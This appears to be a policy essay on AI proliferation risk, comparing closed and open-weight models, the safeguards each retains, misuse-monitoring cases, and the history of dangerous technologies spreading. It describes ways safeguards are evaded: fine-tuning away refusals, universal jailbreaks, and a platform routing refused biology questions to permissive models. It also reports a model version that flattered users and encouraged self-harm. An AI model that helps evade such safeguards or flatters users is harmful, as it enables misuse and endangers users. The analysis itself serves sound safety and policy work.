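Closed models are getting cheaper too. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of solving Zero Energy as $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. If these models kept their safeguards, the lower cost would mostly help legitimate users, but similar price cuts will also help attackers once an open-weight model reaches the same level.

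### How much time defenders get

Toner calls the delay before the best models' capabilities become widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes to keep dangerous AI from malicious people by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards to models. Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic and that some people would attempt one, but thinks that blocking access indefinitely would fail.

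Limiting a fixed capability is harder than limiting the best models. A government might keep track of the few companies that can afford to train the most advanced models. But the ability to help a novice make a pathogen stays equally dangerous as it gets cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. Toner compares this to an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that society should also reduce the harm that widespread AI would do.

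Whether a lag of several months is long enough depends on the defense. A capable software team can fix a reported flaw well within that time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take offline any old systems they can't patch or monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledges that none of this advice is new, which suggests that a few more months of warning won't be enough for organizations that have ignored it for years.

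The backlog of known flaws is a bigger problem. At their pace from September to early November 2026, maintainers would need more than three years to fix the open-source flaws that Anthropic has already reported to them, even if nobody reported any more. An open-weight model that caught up with Mythos Preview within seven months could find many of those flaws before they were fixed.

Biological defenses take longer to put in place than a seven-month lag would allow. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines took more than seven months, and refitting buildings for cleaner air takes years. Governments could buy respirators and screen more DNA orders sooner, but probably not everywhere within seven months.

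Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer, one of which is to delay the spread of a particular capability, for example by keeping new models closed for a while. Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related data from its training. AsiaOne reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without such measures, though nobody outside the company has checked this. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability, but a model that matched the best closed one without surpassing it would meet that aim and still end the buffer.

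Predicting dangerous capabilities before any model has them would also give defenders more time. If evaluators could predict a capability 18 months ahead and open-weight models took another six months to catch up, defenders would have two years. That might be enough to build stockpiles and improve disease monitoring, provided that governments spent money on a danger that didn't yet exist.

In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving meaningful help. That buffer may now be over. By April 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch's general index than GPT-5, released in August 2025. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, and open-weight models may be further behind in that area. If they aren't, defenders have no warning time left for that capability.

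Toner also warns that a buffer could end suddenly if someone found a technique that made existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Nobody would need to release a new model, because the weights would already be on people's computers.

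## What safeguards on closed models prevent and open weights do not

The months before open-weight models catch up help defenders only if attackers can't freely use the closed models in the meantime. Closed developers combine several safeguards. In a risk report, Anthropic lists classifiers, after-the-fact monitoring, access limits, rewards for finding weaknesses, and protection of the weights against theft. Most of these work only because the model runs on computers the developer controls.

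### Which safeguards survive open release

| Safeguard | With a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Users can get past it only with clever prompts | Users can remove it by modifying the model |
| Classifiers | Every request goes through them | Users decide whether to run them |
| Account monitoring | The developer can look for patterns across many requests | Nobody sees what people do with private copies |
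| Bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Vetted access | Only approved users get the riskiest abilities | Possible only before release |
| Withdrawal | The developer can fix the model or take it down | Websites can stop offering it, but existing copies still work |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think that users can undo any model's safeguards with enough extra training, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. It isn't laborious yet, as Guerra's team at RAND found when they tested several open-weight models for biological risk. Removing the safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors, and the models' abilities were comparable to those of leading closed models. Guerra calls such tests snapshots, because nobody can safely test the whole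 path from a question to an attack.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show why it matters whether a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

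Safeguards on closed models also fail. Testers at the nonprofit Far.ai discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. These prompts defeat a model's safeguards on a wide range of subjects. But once xAI and Google know about a jailbreak, they can repair their models for every user.

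### What open-weight models refuse before anyone modifies them

Some developers release open-weight models with few safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's Chinese developer, Z.ai, had published no safety framework for the model.

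CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. It possibly resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI notes that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. Stronger refusals would therefore protect mainly against people who use Z.ai's own service or who give up easily.

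Most developers haven't adapted their safety testing to open release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests assume a closed model, and they propose four standards suited to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and found that one met all four standards and most met none. As a result, outsiders often can't tell from a developer's tests how dangerous a modified copy would be. The other 36 families aren't necessarily dangerous, since many may be too weak to matter.

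### What Anthropic's monitoring found

The developer of a closed model can look at whole accounts, which recovers some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor think a model lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the deception was visible only across the wider operation, in which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. Monitoring found what a filter on single messages would have missed, but only after thousands of people had talked to the fake personas.

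The same report describes five biological cases, which are a harder test. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. The proposal came from civilian researchers but listed a military institute as the site of the work. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to its models from countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

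In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest ones. The company estimates that those models provided mostly clerical help. This is the best evidence in the report that a safeguard can reduce uplift even when it doesn't stop the user.

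The other three cases show what the classifiers let through. In one, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifier did not block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's defenses. The other two cases involved researchers working on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and it mostly did not block this research.

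Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. Counting them in an estimate as 35 attempted attacks a month would be a mistake, because Anthropic has no evidence that any of them was one. Intent is also hard to establish from conversations, because scientists may sincerely misunderstand the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of scientists employed by the Soviet weapons program Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

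The cases can't show how well monitoring works overall, because they include only the people Anthropic caught. To measure the detection rate, a company would have to plant test accounts that imitate malicious users and count how many its staff find. The cases also provide little evidence about lone actors who want mass death, because the people caught were professionals with institutions behind them. At least two of them worked through resellers whose business was getting around restrictions.

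Bans do little against an organized operator. One that works for three weeks before each ban and needs three days to return loses an eighth of its time. A disturbed individual with no supply of false identities would probably lose more, and might attract police attention. But that person could also switch to a model that doesn't refuse, as the platform in the first case did for its customers. The safeguards a user faces are therefore closer to those of the most permissive good model available than to those of the best-guarded one.

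### What safeguards cost defenders

Hugging Face turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after closed models blocked its investigation of a break-in at the company, according to The Next Web. The model's readiness to help with anything worried SaferAI, but it also made the model useful in an emergency. The incident supports the argument in the letter Microsoft published that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Several closed models can refuse to help a defender at once if their safeguards mistake the same work for an attack.

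Blocking some honest requests is hard to avoid, because honest users vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose a company receives a million biology requests a day, 100 of them from people with harmful aims, and its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others. It would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 honest ones. Cutting the error rate on honest requests to 0.1% would still leave about ten honest requests blocked for every harmful one.

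SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often models refuse dangerous biology questions and how often they refuse harmless ones. It found that a model can get safer without refusing more harmless questions.

Vetted access would further reduce the burden of safeguards by exempting known specialists from the strictest filters. Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only this way, because a classifier can't identify an expert's intent. RAND's Guerra points to human genome data, where managed access already gives scientists what they need without opening the data to everyone. But vetting has to examine more than qualifications, because the scientists in Anthropic's cases had real institutional affiliations and grants, and a credential check alone might have approved them. Anthropic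 wants to look at signs from the account and the institution, and to keep enough data to notice misuse.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks openness helps defenders more than attackers overall, since a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence for Delangue's general claim, because Hugging Face is an AI company whose expert staff could get an open-weight model running in the middle of a crisis, which few hospitals could do.

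### Partial remedies for open weights

If developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, users can't recover it by removing the model's refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by removing biological-threat material before training. According to Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, the filtering greatly reduced what models knew about the subject, and the effect survived at least some later tampering. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

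OpenAI researchers, however, found that one version of filtering didn't work on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the details of the method may matter, and comparisons are difficult because developers often don't publish how much they filtered. Filtering seems to last when it removes a whole field of science, but to fail for narrow topics or for habits such as refusing harmful requests. A developer who wants a model to be good at biology can't remove the whole field. Filtering is even harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need most of the same knowledge. When Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on the company's hacking test fell by less than ten points.

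A filtered model can also read whatever its user gives it, so filtering should protect least against someone who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them, and more against a novice who doesn't know which documents to look for.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company imitated a capable adversary by training copies of the model to be as good as possible at biological threat tasks, with access to a web browser, and at hacking competitions. The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields, and was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models.

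OpenAI released the weights on August 5, 2025, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since then, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* The test had assumed that users would remove the safeguards, and these versions show that the assumption was right. They also show that a developer who tests only the unmodified model is testing something many users won't run.

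The method has two weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers could use only the techniques available in 2025, and the company can't undo the release if somebody later finds a better way to train or equip the model. The method also compares the model with other open-weight models, so the baseline rises with each release.

A developer can release a model in stages, giving it to selected users first and adjusting its plans based on what they do. Z.ai did a short version of this with GLM-5.3, which it had found very capable at exploiting software flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models.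 Two weeks is far too short for maintainers to clear their backlog of reported flaws.

### How much a closed lead should change a risk estimate

Suppose the best model is closed, and an open-weight model matches it after a time L, measured in years. Suppose also that closed safeguards stop a share s of the people who would misuse the closed model, and that those people use the best open-weight model instead. If the risk that AI adds grows by a factor g each year, the safeguards reduce it at any moment by

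s × (1 − g^(−L))

The table assumes that safeguards stop 80% of misuse, which is a guess.

| Growth in AI-added risk | Open model follows after 4 months | After 7 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubles each year | 17% | 27% | 60% |
| Grows tenfold each year | 43% | 59% | 79% |

At the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured for hacking, safeguards on closed models reduce the risk that AI adds by roughly a sixth to three-fifths if that risk is growing quickly. They make no difference if that risk has leveled off, because open-weight models will already have caught up on every dangerous capability. If the safeguards stop only 40% of misuse, every figure in the table halves. If AI accounts for a tenth of all the risk from some kind of attack, a 27% cut in AI's contribution lowers the total by less than 3%.

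Long-term estimates should change less than short-term ones. Suppose a new ability creates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe for as long as anyone can misuse it. The chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years is then 18.2%. If perfect safeguards on closed models delay the danger by seven months, that chance falls only to 17.7%. If governments also use the seven months to install a defense that halves the yearly chance, it falls to about 9%. So nearly all the long-term benefit of the delay comes from the defenses installed during it.

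SecureBio likewise judges that even the most robust safeguards on closed models provide little practical security when capable, permissive open-weight models are available. These safeguards protect more where open-weight models lag further behind, but nobody has measured that lag as carefully for hands-on help with biology as for hacking.

Safeguards can also fail to protect closed models' lead. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have covertly collected its models' answers to train their own models, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's experiments, models trained this way could help with dangerous biological or hacking tasks even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects. If these results hold more widely, refusing dangerous questions doesn't stop dangerous abilities from spreading,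 because they come with general reasoning skill. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and Kimi K3's weak results at writing exploits suggest that at least some specialized skills don't transfer so easily.

An estimate should therefore base L on the most permissive developer with a capable model, open or closed. If one company guards its model well but a rival's equally capable model answers the same questions, L is zero, and the careful company's safeguards lower the total risk only to the extent that some people never try the rival's model.

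## How many people would want to cause mass death

Whether someone can switch to a less guarded model matters only if they would use it to do serious harm. Nobody knows how many people would use one to kill on a huge scale, and the number depends partly on what people want.

Omnicidal intent is the wish to kill everyone. Mass-casualty intent is the wish to kill very large numbers of people, usually members of some hated group. Some people and governments don't want mass death but will risk it for another aim, such as winning a war or seizing power. This willingness to risk mass death is probably the most common of the three, and threats and bargaining can influence it.

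People's motives affect which weapons they choose. Someone who hates one country has good reason to avoid a contagious disease, which could soon reach their own family. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, notes that weapons makers have often chosen biological agents that don't spread between people because they are easier to control. So most people who want to cause mass casualties may add to the risk of bounded harm, and far fewer would choose a pandemic.

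### Who might want everyone dead

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) criticizes writers on human extinction for studying dangerous technologies but neglecting the agents who might use them. It divides these agents by whether they would cause a catastrophe through "error or terror". *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) focuses on terror. It defines existential terrorism as violence by individuals or non-state groups that might end humanity or civilization, which would normally exclude even a nuclear bombing of New York.

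Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people will decide to exterminate humanity. Some might be so depressed that they want to take everyone with them, and others might have delusions that order them to do it. But Kallenborn and Ackerman think this would currently be much harder for an individual than for a group, and the members of a group usually have to share the goal. Family loyalty or a taste for excitement can draw someone into an ordinary terrorist group, but probably not into a plot to end the world. Such a plot needs a group with an ideology that calls for exterminating humanity, and few ideologies do.

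The most familiar of these is the belief that a corrupt world must end before a better one can begin. Most people who believe this wait for God or some other outside force to act, and only those who think they must do it themselves are dangerous. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was one such group. A second belief is the extreme environmentalist view that humanity is a disease. In 1989 a writer in *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans. A third possibility is the moral view that only reducing suffering matters, which could be taken to justify killing everyone because that would end all human suffering. Kallenborn and Ackerman, who credit Torres with pointing out this possibility, know of no group that has adopted it.

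Mauroni challenges people who worry about AI and bioterrorism to name one existing terrorist group that wants to cause mass death. Most of Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples are decades old, which supports him. But his challenge leaves out lone actors, who don't belong to a group.

Needing a group makes it harder to cause mass death, because recruiting is difficult and can alert the police. If an AI system could do the work of several specialists, one person could avoid both problems. AI could then increase the danger without changing anyone's motives. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term, mainly because doing so would take so much expertise and money. They add that AI might lower these barriers considerably.

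### Why rare intent could become decisive

Suppose that among people able to carry out a mass-casualty attack, one in ten million tries in any given year. If N people are able and each decides independently, the yearly chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^N

The last column of this invented example assumes that one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

| Able people | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
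|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 10% |

In the table, an attempt goes from unlikely to nearly certain because the number of capable people grows, not because people become more violent. Success remains much less likely than an attempt.

The rate of one in ten million is a guess, but not an unreasonable one. Bostrom's figure of one person in a million who would destroy civilization gives the same rate if a tenth of those people try each year, and Righetti's estimates for people with different levels of training include both higher and lower rates. The more doubtful assumption is that the rate stays the same as more people become able to cause mass death.

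### Whether the newly able resemble the experts

Today's experts have spent years in training, often work under supervision, and have careers to lose. People who gain the ability through AI may have none of these restraints. Suppose that each year one in 100 million of the 100,000 existing experts tries to cause mass death, as does one in 10 million of 10 million newcomers. On average, the experts would make one attempt every thousand years and the newcomers one every year. Attempts would become about a thousand times more frequent, even though the number of able people grew only about a hundredfold.

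Studies of terrorists' education provide some evidence against the view that people who want mass death rarely have the competence to cause it. The terrorism researcher Peter Bergen describes this evidence in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at West Point. In 2006 he and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadi terrorists responsible for five major attacks. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had taken scientific or technical degrees. All the masterminds had degrees. A later study of 335 terrorists with various ideologies found that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had gone to university.

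These findings make it hard to dismiss terrorists as incompetent, but the 79 terrorists are a skewed sample. All of them took part in attacks that worked, so the sample leaves out people who failed early for lack of skill. Engineering is also poor preparation for growing viruses, and Bergen finds that even well-funded groups that included scientists produced only crude chemical weapons.

AI could make violent people's own competence matter less by supplying what they lack. CSIS warns that "evil morons" could become capable of mass destruction with the help of genius-level AI.

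Most people who could get help with an attack from a permissive model will never ask for it, while someone planning an attack may seek out such a model. Download counts therefore greatly overstate the number of people seriously attempting an attack, but those few may be much more dangerous than the average user.

### From wishing to trying

The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said that he would sacrifice himself to press a button if it meant that millions of people would die. Unlike pressing a button, preparing an attack may take months of secret work, during which a person can lose interest, have second thoughts or get caught. A count of people who say they want mass death would therefore greatly overstate the number who would act, though the gap should narrow as attacks get easier.

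Mauroni also asks why a disturbed person would use a pathogen instead of buying a rifle. Guns have so far worked better for people who simply want to kill many others, as Bergen illustrates by comparing two attacks. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI traced to one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers, killed five.

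That would no longer hold if AI made the harder weapons reliable. Bergen quotes Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, who write that terrorists "are not technological pioneers in the conventional sense, but they are often capable adopters." He also cites interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction, but they suggest terrorists will use AI once it helps with things they already do.

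Past attacks are a poor guide to how many people would try to cause mass death. CTC Sentinel's *Going Viral* draws on a database that contained 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017. The database can't include people who considered an attack but gave up because it looked too hard, and those are the people whose behavior AI might change.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* makes a rough estimate from the record of chemical and biological terrorism, in which attacks ten times as deadly are about a third as common. If that pattern held at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. The curve behind this estimate was fitted to mostly small attacks and combines the effects of intent, skill and luck, so it can't show what would happen if only skill improved.

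### Imitation

The number of people who want mass death also changes over time. Ideologies gain and lose followers, and more people may reach a personal crisis in some years than in others. A single well-publicized attack could give the idea to people who would not otherwise have thought of it. Mass shootings in the United States may spread partly in this way, and an AI-assisted biological attack might prompt imitators even if it killed few people.

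If each attempt inspires 0.8 more on average, an original attempt and its imitations form a cluster that averages five attempts, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If an original attempt happens once every five years on average, there is still an average of one attempt a year, as in the third row of the table. But the chance that a new cluster starts in a given year is only 18%, compared with a 63% chance of at least one attempt if everyone acted independently. Because attempts come in bursts, a quiet decade is weaker evidence of safety than it would be without imitation.

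A failed attack might discourage imitators rather than inspire them, and governments would tighten security after a first attack. It's hard to say whether an attack would do more to encourage or to prevent others. Warnings about AI and pandemics could also give someone the idea of an attack, though those who issue them can reasonably reply that governments won't prepare for a danger nobody mentions.

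Detecting a change in intent would also be difficult. Hersman and Nelson (2026) point out in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that governments hold classified intelligence about violent groups, while AI companies hold the data on suspicious users. They want the two to work together and warn that someone who uses AI to explore a chemical attack may be rehearsing for a biological one.

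### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

The arithmetic so far treats everyone able to cause mass death alike, while Sandberg and Nelson's model separates weak actors from strong ones. In their model, when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step largely determines who can succeed.

Suppose a weak actor has a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing the hardest step of an attack and a strong actor has a 50% chance. If AI made every other step certain to succeed, 10,000 weak actors would produce one success on average, and ten strong actors would produce five. If AI also raised the weak actors' chance at the hardest step to 1 in 100, they would produce 100 successes on average. An AI that helps only with the hardest step may therefore matter more than one that helps with all the others.

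Montague thinks it is overwhelmingly hard to find out whether a newly engineered organism would spread in the real world. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it, and argues that even a superintelligent AI could not calculate the answer from the organism's design. He concludes that only a well-funded program that intends harm could produce a new pathogen capable of a global catastrophe.

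If he is right, growth in the number of amateurs hardly matters. But his figures are his own judgments, and his argument is mainly about new pathogens. He thinks the world could respond much faster to a known one. He also says Sandberg and Nelson attribute most of the danger to the many weak actors, but in their abstract they say this only about attacks that take few steps.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, writing in CTC Sentinel (2022), argues that the main new risks of biological attack come from knowledgeable scientists with questionable motives, groups backed by hostile states, and irresponsible experimenters. The scientists already have the skills a novice would need from AI, so wider public access to models helps them less. Laboratories can also vet and supervise their staff, which is not possible for everyone who owns a laptop.

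States have even less need of a public chatbot, but they rarely have a reason to start a pandemic that would kill their own citizens. The greater danger may be that a government develops a contagious weapon as a threat and then loses control of it, an example of Torres's "error". *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) focuses on shaping governments' intentions to keep them from developing or using such weapons. Montague favors less effort on controlling access to biotechnology and more on intelligence gathering, because a program of the size he has in mind would be hard to hide.

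How much AI proliferation adds to total risk depends on how much of that risk comes from novices. Suppose that spreading AI triples the risk from novices and leaves the risk from states and insiders unchanged. The total then rises by 40% if novices account for 20% of the initial risk, and by 160% if they account for 80%.

The number and skill of people who would want to cause mass death also affect what scientists should publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* argues that researchers can share dangerous but easily discovered facts if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but that doing so can be risky if they are many and unskilled. Similarly, publishing an AI model's weights would help a state weapons program less than it would help a novice, because the program could use a stolen model or train its own.

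## What happened when earlier dangerous technologies spread

Dangerous technologies have reached novices before. Governments mostly failed to keep dynamite, automatic rifles, toxic chemicals, drones and hacking software from violent people, though nuclear weapons stayed with a few states. This history is good evidence that some people will use a new weapon once they can get it, but weaker evidence about how many people they would kill with an engineered virus.

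### Open and closed technologies

In *Power to the People* (2020), Cronin distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons, which governments or scientific elites keep to themselves, from open ones, which anyone can buy and put to new uses. She finds that terrorists mostly use common products in unexpected ways.

Cronin's main example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel intended for peaceful uses such as mining. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of her book, describes how rivals copied it until there were as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to regulate a product that railroads and mines wanted. Armies found it unsuitable for artillery, and their experts didn't foresee what anarchists would do with small bombs. According to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), Cronin counted 1,291 reported bombings, the vast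 majority within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that access to explosives mattered, although the factories were presumably in industrial regions, where many anarchists and angry workers already lived.

Most of these attacks were small. The 1920 Wall Street bombing, one of the worst, killed 30 people and wounded over 300. Cronin argues that regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which failed to regulate, they continued until the government dealt with the grievances behind them. This comparison is weak evidence because countries differ in many other ways, but it suggests that controls can still help after a technology has spread.

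The Soviet Union kept the AK-47 rifle secret at first and didn't supply it to North Korea during the Korean War. After Stalin's death, Soviet leaders used it to win allies, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950. Cronin cautions that the rifle explains only part of this rise, and the collapse of the colonial empires must explain some of it too. The figures also don't measure massacres.

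Drones spread faster. In 2011 a Massachusetts man was caught planning to attack the Pentagon with a remote-controlled plane. In 2017 the Islamic State flew 70 drone missions in one day and nearly stopped the Iraqi army from moving.

| Technology | How far it spread | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Factories in many countries within decades | Many bombings, most of them small |
| AK-47 | Secret until 1956, then mass-produced in several countries | Rebels won more often |
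| Toxic chemicals | Industry sells many of them | Hundreds of terrorist incidents, and a few with very many injured |
| Drones | Hobbyists could buy them cheaply by the 2010s | Attacks on soldiers, ammunition depots and an oil plant |
| Hacking tools | Anyone can download many of them | Huge financial losses and few known deaths |
| Synthetic biology | Methods have become simpler since the 1990s | A few small attacks, but no known deliberate epidemic |
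| Nuclear weapons | Nine states in about 80 years | No terrorist has exploded one |

Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, wondered why Cronin chose dynamite and the AK-47 over other weapons. Violent groups adopted both, so these two cases can't show what share of open technologies become popular weapons.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that a stick of dynamite or a rifle can do only so much harm, so even a large rise in attacks caused limited deaths. Among the open technologies in the table, only hacking tools have often produced self-replicating harm, and a few worms did much of the damage from those tools. The history of small bombs therefore gives little reassurance about a contagious virus, though it does suggest that many more people would attempt attacks.

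Nuclear weapons have been kept from spreading widely for a long time, mainly because fissile material is so hard to make. Aum Shinrikyo bought land in Australia to look for uranium but never built a bomb. An AI model's weights are more like a recipe for dynamite, since anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing.

### What happened with toxic chemicals

Toxic chemicals are a closer precedent for biology because they can injure thousands of people at once, but terrorists have seldom used them. Chemical, biological and radiological weapons featured in 0.2% of terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2019, according to *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel*, a paper on emergency medicine.

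*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* counts 353 chemical incidents. The annual number peaked at 32 in 2016 and fell to between three and five by 2020–2021. Chemicals didn't become that much harder to get in five years, so the fall probably had more to do with changes in the violent groups, including the defeat of the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. An estimate based only on access to chemicals would have missed the fall.

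The same study counts 44 deaths and 996 injuries in total, and attributes 7 of the deaths and 500 of the injuries to Aum's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. The Tokyo figures seem to be wrong. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and 500 is the usual injury figure for the cult's earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto. With the higher figure, a single attack would account for most of the injuries in 50 years of chemical terrorism. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* similarly found that attackers in the region used explosives 18 times as often as chemicals, but that the three attacks with the most casualties were chemical.

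### Three attacks

In 1984 leaders of the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, planned to win a county election by making other residents too ill to vote. As a rehearsal, members contaminated salad bars at ten restaurants with salmonella. At least 751 people fell ill (CHDS, *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack*), and 45 went to the hospital (Federation of American Scientists, *The Birth of Bioterrorism*). Nobody died, and the cult never carried out the election-day attack. One account (Oxford University Press, 2009) suggests that the plot was less bioterrorism than a crude attempt to rig an election.

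Health officials had considered a deliberate attack unlikely, and one of the largest biological attacks on record was nearly mistaken for ordinary food poisoning. It was discovered only when the FBI investigated the cult for other crimes.

Aum Shinrikyo did want to kill large numbers of people. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews that a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, held with former members, some of them on death row. After the cult's humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election, its leader, Shoko Asahara, ordered his followers to acquire biological weapons. They sprayed large amounts of material around Tokyo and apparently harmed no one, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Most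 likely, they never had a dangerous strain. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The cult turned to sarin and used it to kill people in Matsumoto and then in Tokyo.

In 1993 neighbors complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

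The anthrax letters of 2001 went to news organizations and the US Congress. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 17 infections and five deaths, the only deaths in a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014. If the FBI was right that a government anthrax researcher sent the letters, the sender had far more relevant skill than anyone in Aum. But mailing anthrax in envelopes is a poor way to kill thousands of people, which suggests that he wasn't trying to.

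The Rajneeshees wanted to win an election, Aum wanted mass death but lacked the skill to cause it, and the anthrax sender apparently had the skill but did not want to kill on that scale. The danger would come from someone with both the skill and the intent.

### Skill, organization or luck

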